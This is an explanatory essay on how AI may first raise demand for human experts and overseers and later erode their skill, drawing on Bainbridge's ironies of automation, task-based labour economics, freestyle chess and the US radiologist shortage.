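# Complementarity before substitution: how AI first raises the demand for human overseers and may then erode their skill

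## What does it mean to say that AI first needs human experts and then weakens them?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system's work and have the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Companies that sell AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, similarly ask customers to approve actions and double-check results. Both require people who know the work well enough to notice the AI's mistakes, and there may not be enough of them. AI that does part of an expert's job may at first increase demand for the expert, because somebody has to do the rest of the job and check the AI's work. But the same AI takes away the everyday practice through which the expert learned the job and stayed good at it.

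The idea is older than modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out most of it in 1983, for operators of industrial plants, and writers on AI have lately taken it up again. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put it in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer". An opinion article, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, has the same thought, that a better-performing AI can make oversight weaker. Short versions like these run several claims together. There are at least four:

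1. Automating part of a job raises the demand for experts to do the rest of it.
2. Automation removes the practice that gave those experts their skill and kept it up.
3. The experts who remain come to defer to the machine.
4. Human oversight therefore gets weaker as AI systems get better.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) mentions that people often say they have become worse at mental arithmetic since calculators took it over, but employers don't hire more arithmeticians as a result. Automation can also make a job more valuable with no loss of skill, if the employer replaces the lost practice with training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a theoretical model of what an organisation needs when one of its checks drops out for a while, allows for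 this. Deference doesn't depend on demand or on lost practice, since a fully skilled expert can follow bad advice on the first day with a new system. Oversight can weaken without any change in the experts if the system becomes too fast for anyone to follow.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a restaurant buys a dishwasher. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) lists dishwashers and cash machines among the tools that work without oversight. The machine is a substitute for the labour of the person who used to scrub the plates, so the better and cheaper it gets, the less anyone will pay for an hour of scrubbing. But it complements the cook. If the kitchen used to run out of clean plates on busy nights, it can now serve more meals, and an hour of cooking is worth more. Cooking has also become the bottleneck task, meaning a task that people still do and whose quality limits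 the value of everything else in the job.

In most expert jobs, AI can substitute for the expert in some tasks and complement the same expert in others. The Atlantic article makes this point about radiologists, whose work includes tasks that a program for reading X-rays cannot do. The economist David Autor is fairly optimistic about such cases. Autor (2024) argues that tools like calculators and chainsaws have generally amplified expertise and seldom replaced it. He is generalising from past tools, though, and *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) also considers a future in which more capable machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise.

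Checking is itself a task, so AI can either complement or substitute for human skill at it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives an exact condition: machine checking substitutes for human skill if a more precise machine reduces the number of errors that an extra unit of human skill would remove. This condition holds, and human skill loses value, when people catch mostly the same errors as the machine, but it may not hold when they catch different ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI augments experts as a whole for as long as they use their accumulated experience to steer the machine's work and vouch for it, and substitutes for them once firms automate the checking or stop doing it.

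### Doing a task and checking it

A lawyer who drafts a contract has to write every clause, while one who reviews a draft has to notice what is wrong with it and, harder, what is missing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes this skill of evaluating output from judgement in the economist's sense, which is knowing what to want and what counts as success. Handing work to a machine has no obvious effect on that kind of judgement, but it seems much more likely to erode the skill of evaluating output, if that skill comes from having done the work.

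In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) gave 18 people a tracking task on a screen. Some steered the system and others watched it run, and everyone had to notice when its behaviour changed. The people who steered noticed faster and more accurately. Skill gained by steering also carried over when people switched to watching, but not the other way round. If that holds for expert work in general, an organisation that moves everyone from doing to checking is relying on skill that checking will not renew.

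It is a small laboratory study. In *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron (2019) reviewed the wider research on how people detect failures in automated systems and called the comparisons between manual and automatic control sparse and contradictory. In a 1977 experiment, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft and missed failures only on the axis they were flying by hand. They missed none when the autopilot flew that axis. A suggestion from 1981, which Gawron finds plausible, would reconcile the results: controlling a system helps people detect failures when it gives them useful cues and leaves them attention to spare, and otherwise it just adds work.

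That explains who does better during the task, but it doesn't affect the carry-over result, because professional pilots in 1977 had presumably all learned to fly by hand. Their performance shows that skilled people can monitor well, but monitoring may still be a poor way to become skilled.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discusses process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks are monitoring whether the automatic system is working, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it is not.

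Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner. People also mostly have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

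Stepping in also requires knowledge. Bainbridge argues that people quickly recall only what they use often, and that they acquire this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice does little good. In 1983 the people watching automated plants were mostly former manual operators, and Bainbridge reports a worry that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that feel and must act on very little information.

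Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

A worse difficulty is that the operator is supposed to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer decides faster and weighs more factors, so nobody can follow its decisions step by step in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is hard to see what the operator would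 judge them by.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get the least practice.

Bainbridge supports her reasoning with studies of skill and attention, but she did not measure operators before and after automation. Her argument also depends on interventions being rare. She acknowledges that where alarms go off all day, operators get plenty of experience in their normal work. An unreliable system therefore keeps its overseers in practice, and the problem grows as the system improves. She also does not discuss hiring. She claims that the operator's contribution may become more crucial, but that could be true even if a plant employs one crucial operator where it used to employ twenty, so the demand for experts needs separate evidence.

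### Three ways an overseer can fail

A driver is supervising a car that steers itself. A parked car ahead has its front wheels turned towards the road. The automation does not react, and the two cars collide when the parked car pulls out. Perhaps the driver didn't notice the turned wheels, or didn't work out what they meant. Perhaps she noticed and felt uneasy, but left it to the automation because it had always worked before. Or perhaps she noticed and took the wheel, but steered badly because she had hardly driven by hand for a year. An investigator could call any of these "human error", but they would need very different remedies.

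A driver who missed the turned wheels had lost situation awareness, the human-factors term for perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Even a highly skilled driver can lose it by looking away for ten seconds, and needs information and time to absorb it to recover. Automation can also improve situation awareness. De Winter and colleagues cite studies in which automated driving did so for drivers who had a reason to stay attentive, probably because it left them more attention to spare.

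The driver who left it to the machine showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses the standard labels for these two forms, commission and omission. The person has the skill and the information but fails to use them, so more practice at the task would not obviously help. Having the expert decide before seeing the AI's decision might help, because Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before forming their own.

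Deskilling is the loss through disuse of a skill that a person already had, as when someone steers badly after a year without practice. The remedy is practice, and sometimes a little is enough. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane on target. When they returned one or two years later, they had got worse, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. Such a quick recovery helps only people who have time to practise before they need the skill. De Winter and colleagues also warn that there is little experimental evidence that automation causes deskilling, because getting it would take a long study in which one group agreed to give up the automation.

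Never-skilling, unlike deskilling, happens when a person fails to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which they would have learned it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists both as risks for medical trainees. A refresher course cannot fix never-skilling, because there is no earlier skill to restore. Bainbridge uses "deskilling" in an older sense, for a job that has come to require less skill. That can happen well before the person in the job loses any ability.

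One way to distinguish these failures is to switch the machine off and measure the person's unaided performance. Someone who was only deferring should do well at once, and someone who had lost track should do well after a few minutes of catching up. Someone whose skill has decayed will do badly at first, even with all the information in front of them. Counting missed errors alone cannot separate these cases. The failures also reinforce one another. De Winter and colleagues list low skill and low confidence among the suggested causes of overreliance, so a person whose skill is declining may well rely more on the machine.

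### What oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. To monitor well, they need the right information and must notice and correctly interpret the relevant signs in it. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and an action that is still feasible.

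Oversight capacity is the skill, time and information that let people detect and correct a system's errors. Counting overseers does not measure it, because ten reviewers with thirty seconds for each case may well catch fewer errors than two reviewers with ten minutes.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which matters for the claim that oversight weakens as AI improves. In an invented example, a system makes ten errors in every hundred cases and its overseers catch eight, so two get through. Some years later, a better system makes two errors in a hundred, and its overseers, now out of practice, catch one. Oversight has become weaker, since it now stops half of the errors instead of four in five, but only one error gets through instead of two. Whether people are safer depends on how bad that error is and on how well the overseers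 handle all hundred cases themselves when the system stops working.

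## Why can better machines raise the demand for human experts before replacing them?

Economists analyze how automation affects the demand for experts by splitting a job into tasks. When a machine takes over some of those tasks, the effect on workers depends on what happens to the remaining tasks and on how much more of the product customers buy.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) starts from the identity that an industry's total wage bill equals the value it adds multiplied by labour's share of that value. Automation lowers labour's share because machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). But firms automate because it is cheaper, so the industry adds more value and needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect).

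Suppose an industry adds $100 million of value and workers receive 60% of it. If automation raises the value to $130 million and cuts the workers' share to 50%, the wage bill rises from $60 million to $65 million. If the value reaches only $110 million, the wage bill falls to $55 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, than about brilliant machines. So-so technologies are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo also expect automation to help labour demand more where wages are high and workers are scarce, because each replaced hour then saves more. Experts tend to be both expensive and scarce, so this is mildly encouraging for them.

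New technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Nineteenth-century mechanisation created work for machinists, repairmen and managers. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Checking an AI's output looks like such a task, but machines might take it over. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that machines have the advantage in some new tasks, such as automated detection.

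Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced US labour demand by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. These estimates are indirect, because they inferred them from changes in labour's share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, rather than observing tasks move between workers and machines. If workers lost bargaining power for some other reason, they would probably have counted that as automation.

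### When cheaper output means more jobs

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. Suppose each worker can now make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker and dismisses the other nine. If a lower price leads customers to buy two hundred a day, the firm needs twenty workers.

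Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which unit sales rise when the price falls by 1%. As long as the price falls in proportion to the labour needed for each unit, employment rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose each worker's output doubles and the price halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow to about 2.8 times their old level and employment to about 1.4 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow to about 1.4 times their old level, and the industry needs about 30% fewer workers.

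The economist James Bessen used bank tellers as his example. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks. The average urban branch in the United States went from 21 tellers to 13, according to *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers, But Today's Tech Will*, a blog post by MX, which sells software to banks. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. If every branch had shrunk that much, banks would have needed about 60% more of them to employ as many tellers as before. Yet the number of tellers roughly doubled, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School. This does not prove that cash machines caused the growth, because banks may have had other reasons to open branches.

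The growth didn't last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that teller employment would fall by 12% between 2018 and 2028, partly because of better cash machines but mainly because customers who could deposit a cheque by phone no longer needed to visit a branch. Cash machines had left tellers to handle customers' other business, but online banking then gave customers less reason to come in.

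Accounting has had no such reversal so far. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024, despite decades of software for this work. A widely cited 2017 forecast put the chance of computerisation in each of these four fields at 97% or more.

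### Tasks that multiply

Demand for the product explains how many people an industry needs, but an hour of an expert's work can also become more valuable, because the value of one task can depend on how well the others are done. A contract with nine good clauses and one disastrous one may be worth nothing. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production by multiplying the qualities of the steps instead of adding them. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

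In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. They call this the focus mechanism. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, good work by the machine also makes good work by the person worth more.

A toy case, invented here and much simpler than their model, shows how this can first raise and then destroy the value of human work. A job has three tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. When a person does a task, its quality is three times the share of the day spent on it, so someone who splits the day evenly does every task at quality 1 and produces an output of 1. Machines are free and can do any task at quality *m*.

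Even a machine that does a task only half as well as the person did (*m* = 0.5) is useful, because handing over one task lets the person spend half a day on each of the others and do them at quality 1.5. Output rises to 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 1.13. Once *m* is above 0.75, it is best to hand over two tasks. The person then spends the whole day on the last one and does it at quality 3, so output is 3*m*². Machines alone would produce *m*³, so the human adds 3*m*² − *m*³, or *m*²(3 − *m*).

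| Machine quality *m* | Output with the human | Output without | What the human adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.75 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 15.63 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

When *m* is 1, the machine can do every task as well as the person originally did, yet the person adds twice as much as before there were machines. The person's contribution peaks at 4, when *m* is 2. The machine is then better at every task than the person originally was, but still worse at the last task than the person has become. When *m* reaches 3, the machine matches the person at that task too, and the person adds nothing.

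The share of output that depends on the human falls throughout, from two thirds when *m* is 1 to one third when *m* is 2. So people can become more valuable in absolute terms even as machines account for a growing share of output. People's value may also fall faster than it rose. If machine quality improves by the same percentage every year, the rise from *m* = 0.75 to the peak takes about 2.4 times as long as the fall from the peak to zero.

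The toy model leaves out prices, wages and the supply of experts. Customers may not want twelve times as much output, and they will probably pay less for each unit. A person who adds 4 does not necessarily earn 4, since the employer may be able to hire someone else. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that a credible prospect of full automation strengthens the employer's position even while the worker's contribution grows. And if experts take ten years to train, people who start because pay is high may qualify after the peak has passed.

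Many published "exposure" scores for occupations add up the tasks that AI could affect. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements. In the toy case, a job would get the highest possible score if the machine matched the worker's old quality on every task, even though the worker's value would have doubled.

### Why pay and headcount can move in opposite directions

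In the toy case, all three tasks need the same skill. In real jobs, some tasks take years to learn and others take an afternoon, and Autor and Thompson argue that it matters which kind machines take over. They compare two US occupations whose routine work computers took over during the past 40 years. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their number rose by 175%.

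Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left clerks with complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people could do that work, so employers had to pay them more. By contrast, inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and price calculations, which had needed training. That left mostly counting and stocking shelves, which many more people could do.

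Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how much expertise a task required by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18%, and employment tended to fall because fewer people qualified. Losing tasks in general lowered both wages and employment. Vocabulary is an indirect measure of expertise, and other things changed over those decades. For example, the growth of online shopping presumably created many jobs for inventory clerks that had little to do with how easy the work had become.

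An organisation may end up with fewer overseers, each more skilled and better paid, if AI takes over the inexpert parts of a job. If AI instead takes over the expert parts and leaves people only to approve its output, the organisation may employ more overseers than before but have less oversight capacity.

### Chess

Chess machines have already passed through the whole range of quality. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a chess program, or engine. People came to call a human-engine team a centaur. From 2005, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any kind of help. Two amateurs who were good with chess software won the first, although many people had expected the grandmasters to win.

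Accounts differ on when the human partner stopped being useful. In 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought it was already becoming hard to see any major advantage in pairing a human with an engine over using the engine alone. In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that an engine with the right operator could beat the best engines.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Ken Regan compared the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008 with those in 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. He judged all the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move. But their average error, measured in two ways, was slightly larger than the engines'.

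The size of errors seems the better guide, because choosing Stockfish's second-best move does little harm if it is almost as good as the best. Regan's comparison is imperfect because the events had different time limits and he did not count wins between centaurs and engines. But it suggests that the human contribution was already modest by 2008.

At a large freestyle chess tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur (a human-engine team) came third. One tournament proves little, but the evidence suggests that the human partner stopped making a clear difference some time between 2008 and 2017, roughly ten to twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The data don't support an exact year.

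### Amodei on the "centaur phase"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the chess comparison to programming in a 2026 interview. He said software was in a "centaur phase" that might be brief.

Amodei sounded more optimistic at a press briefing that May, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their day and makes them about ten times as productive. He mentioned Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If a legal case used to take ten hours and AI does nine of them instantly, the remaining hour limits how fast the case can be finished.

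He also mentioned the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led to greater use of coal. For lawyers, this would mean that cheaper legal services attract enough new clients to keep them all busy. But if each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, the number of cases has to grow tenfold to keep the same number of lawyers in work.

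Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause serious disruption. Lichtenberg observes that the Jevons argument stops working when change is this fast, because markets need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain. He also suggests that Anthropic may benefit if its chief executive sounds more cheerful, after a year of warnings that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Still, Amodei's two statements are compatible. In the toy case, the last task fills the worker's whole day both when *m* is 1 and when *m* is 2.9, just before the worker becomes unnecessary.

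### Why a bottleneck might last

The toy case assumes that machines get better at all three tasks together. If their quality at the third task instead stays at 1 while they keep improving at the other two, the human adds *m*² × (3 − 1), or 2*m*², which keeps growing as *m* rises. So people who expect a short centaur phase and people who expect a long one disagree largely about whether some necessary part of the job will remain hard to automate.

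Chess was about the least favourable case for the human partner, because only the strength of the moves counts. Once engines chose better moves than people did, the partner had no other task. Most experts also deal with clients, colleagues and situations their job descriptions don't cover. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, suggests that economists' lists of tasks may miss much of what a job involves. He says that the number of radiologists keeps growing although he knows of no identified task at which they beat AI. He also expects most readers to say that automating every task they could list would not automate their own job.

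That is a fair warning against dismissing a profession because of benchmark results. But if nobody can name the part of the job that still needs people, it is hard to predict when a machine will be able to do it.

Employers can also create new bottlenecks by changing the job. In Gans's example, a hospital whose AI begins to read images could give its radiologists a broader role, advising other doctors and supervising the AI, or it could split the work between a senior clinician and a specialist in monitoring the model. Autor and Thompson call the expectation that the world will run out of new expertise to master the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they add that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old expertise lost its value, as when factory workers lost their jobs to machines and rarely became programmers.

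The law can also prolong a bottleneck. If a rule requires a person to approve each decision, the job survives no matter how good the AI becomes, even if that person never catches an error.

### Jobs that may have no complementary phase

The focus mechanism works only if the worker has other tasks to focus on. In a job with a single task, which a person does at quality 1 and a machine at quality *m*, the human adds 1 − *m*, so the human's contribution shrinks as soon as the machine improves. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and Imas worries about the long-haul drivers among them because their job is mostly driving, while other people do much of the loading and logistics.

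Employers also have more reason to automate narrow jobs than broad ones. Imas supposes that automating one task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, the firm still has to employ someone. If it is the last remaining task, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the article warned that white-collar workers in broad jobs will become "more and more valuable" before they suddenly lose that value, because firms may put off the final investment until most of the other tasks are automated and then replace the workers all at once.

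Experts may also miss the complementary phase if the machine takes over the expert task first. London taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets before ride-hailing apps with satellite navigation gave the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. There are as many London cabbies as ever, according to the National Academies, but their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived. In Yokohama, an AI program that suggested routes largely removed experienced taxi drivers' advantage over new ones.

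The machine may also improve so fast that it skips the complementary phase. In the toy case, this would happen if it jumped from quality 0.4, where it is not yet worth using for even one task, to quality 3. Go came fairly close to this. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, won a game against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, though he lost the match. A year later, a newer version won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, so a human partner could have been useful for about a year at most.

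## Is AI the reason radiologists are in such demand?

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI.

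Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was well placed to predict that AI would take over diagnosis from images. But his advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans doctors would order, and he had no special knowledge of either.

Some people now claim that AI created the demand. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), the number of US radiologists grew because working with AI made them more effective. Slashdot's *AI Led To an Increase In Radiologists, Not a Decrease* summarises a Financial Times article claiming that AI also raises demand by creating new oversight tasks and increasing the number of scans. If this is right, radiology is an example of the complementary phase. But an occupation can grow for other reasons while AI spreads through it.

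### Headcount, pay and workload

Counts of American radiologists differ, but all show modest growth. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a study by Ajay Malhotra and colleagues at Yale, which found 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%. The population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports a 17.3% rise between 2014 and 2023 among radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed put growth over the past decade at about 10%.

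Pay and vacancies suggest stronger demand. The average salary rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open posts, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals also increased the number of diagnostic radiology training places from 1,208 in 2025 to 1,239 in 2026, according to match results from AuntMinnie (2026). Including interventional radiology, which uses imaging to guide treatment, the 2026 total was 1,478, up 5%. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that the number of applicants fell. Some radiologists worry that talk of AI is putting students off, but programmes still filled about 98% of the diagnostic places.

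The number of working radiologists is poor evidence of whether AI has raised or lowered demand for them. Specialist training takes five or six years, so most radiologists who started practising by 2022 had begun training by about 2017, when hospitals had hardly any modern AI. When employers can't fill their posts, the number of people working mainly reflects how many were trained and how many have left. A moderate fall in demand would reduce vacancies and pay, possibly without changing headcount.

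If AI raised demand for radiologists by making them more productive, each one should be reading more scans. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of 46 million exams at about 170 US sites. Between 2018 and early 2024, the number of exams rose by about 31% and the number of radiologists by nearly 24%. The average radiologist read 49.1 exams a day at the start and 49.4 at the end.

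These figures aren't quite consistent. Radiologists also worked almost 5% fewer days, so 24% more of them working at the same pace would have read only about 18% more exams. Perhaps the daily average gives every radiologist equal weight, which would hide the effect of the busiest quarter, whose daily load rose by 31%. Judging by the totals, output per day may have risen by about 11%. Counting exams also treats a chest X-ray and a complicated CT scan as equal, so it would miss a shift towards harder work. Still, 11% over six years is a small gain, and the busiest radiologists may simply have worked harder.

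Scans are also waiting longer for a report. For Medicare patients, the wait rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, with most of the increase after 2021, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*. The researchers suspect that radiologists are working at or near capacity. AI may have kept the delays from getting even worse, but it hasn't removed the bottleneck.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with AI

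The US population is ageing, and older people have more scans. More people also have health insurance than before the Affordable Care Act. Meanwhile, radiologists are leaving the profession faster. The ACR reports that the share who left each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, and most of that rise came before the pandemic.

The supply of radiologists responds slowly to demand because it depends on the number of training places, many of which the federal government helps pay for. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports that the American College of Radiology has asked Congress to give radiology priority when it funds more places. Training places in radiology grew by 66% between 2002 and 2025, compared with 89% across all medical specialties, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population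 growth*.

Other doctors make a useful comparison group because most of them work in specialties with far fewer AI products. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration projects that in 2038 the United States will have 88% of the physicians it needs and 90% of the radiologists. These projections depend on assumptions about how much care people will use. But if AI were the main cause of the radiologist shortage, the shortage would probably be unusually large, and it seems to be about average.

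The shortage of radiologists may even be driving AI adoption, rather than the reverse. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports a market-data company's finding that hospitals are buying AI because of the shortage, mainly to get through more scans. If so, AI use and demand for radiologists would rise together even if AI added nothing to that demand.

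### How much of the work AI does

Radiology has more AI products than any other medical field. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 1,041 of them for radiology. But only 48% of radiologists used AI, according to one 2024 estimate, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying it reported a high degree of success.

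Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, explains that most of the products look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans that radiologists read. A radiologist who wanted AI help with everything would need dozens of programs and would have to know which one to use. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers didn't use. Newer systems are broader. In June 2026, the developer Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to software that drafts whole chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status speeds up review but does not allow Aidoc to sell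 the software.

Wide use wouldn't prove usefulness. Early programs for marking suspicious spots on mammograms won FDA approval in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists about $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with one. By 2010, radiologists were using them for roughly 74% of US mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. (Radiologists also tended to miss cancers that the software had not marked.) The software probably did raise demand for radiologists, but by wasting their time on false alarms. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

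Some radiologists think today's AI still adds work. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), Andrew Moriarity compares it to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. So the Financial Times argument may be partly right, because AI does create oversight tasks. But those tasks should need fewer people as the software improves.

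### The switch from film to digital

Better evidence for complementarity comes from an earlier technology, the digital images that replaced film in hospitals in the early 2000s. Vancouver General Hospital found that within a year of going filmless, its radiologists' productivity had risen by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. The median wait for an X-ray report also fell, from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to hospital.

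Doctors responded by ordering more scans. US imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, although doctor visits did not rise as much. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common. According to Works in Progress, no radiologists lost their jobs.

This is the elasticity argument, with waiting time in place of price. Whether the extra demand was enough to keep everyone busy depends on the type of scan. If use rises by 60% and productivity by 27%, hospitals need about 26% more hours of reading for the same number of patients. If productivity rises by 98%, they need about 19% fewer. The true effect is uncertain, because the productivity figures come from one Canadian hospital and the scanners themselves were getting faster too. Still, higher output per radiologist, shorter waits and many more scans are what a complementary technology should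 produce. In the AI decade, the number of scans has also gone up, but output per radiologist has hardly changed and waits have lengthened.

A perfect image-reading AI might have about as large an effect as digital imaging did. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that instantly, and the rest of the work grew in proportion to the number of patients, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases. An increase in imaging like that of 2000–2008 would absorb the whole gain. A reader's comment on the Works in Progress article objects that the 36% is misleadingly low, because the study counted meals as part of the working day and included teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do. The objection seems fair. For someone who reads scans for 70% of the day, the same calculation gives more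 than three times as many cases, and it is much harder to imagine doctors ordering that many scans.

### What the law and insurers require

In the United States, regulation, payment rules and malpractice insurance would make it hard for a hospital to replace its radiologists with AI, however good the AI was. The FDA treats most radiology software as an aid, so a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report. Software that works alone must meet a much higher standard, which includes showing that it will refuse images it cannot handle. Medicare and Medicaid pay only when a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice policies cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers fear that a faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed.

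One argument is that these obstacles make radiology a poor guide to how AI will affect other jobs. Patients can't legally buy a diagnosis from a radiology program, and a hospital that sold them such a diagnosis would lose both its payment and its insurance cover. Few occupations have this much protection. For example, no law requires a copywriter to sign adverts written by an AI.

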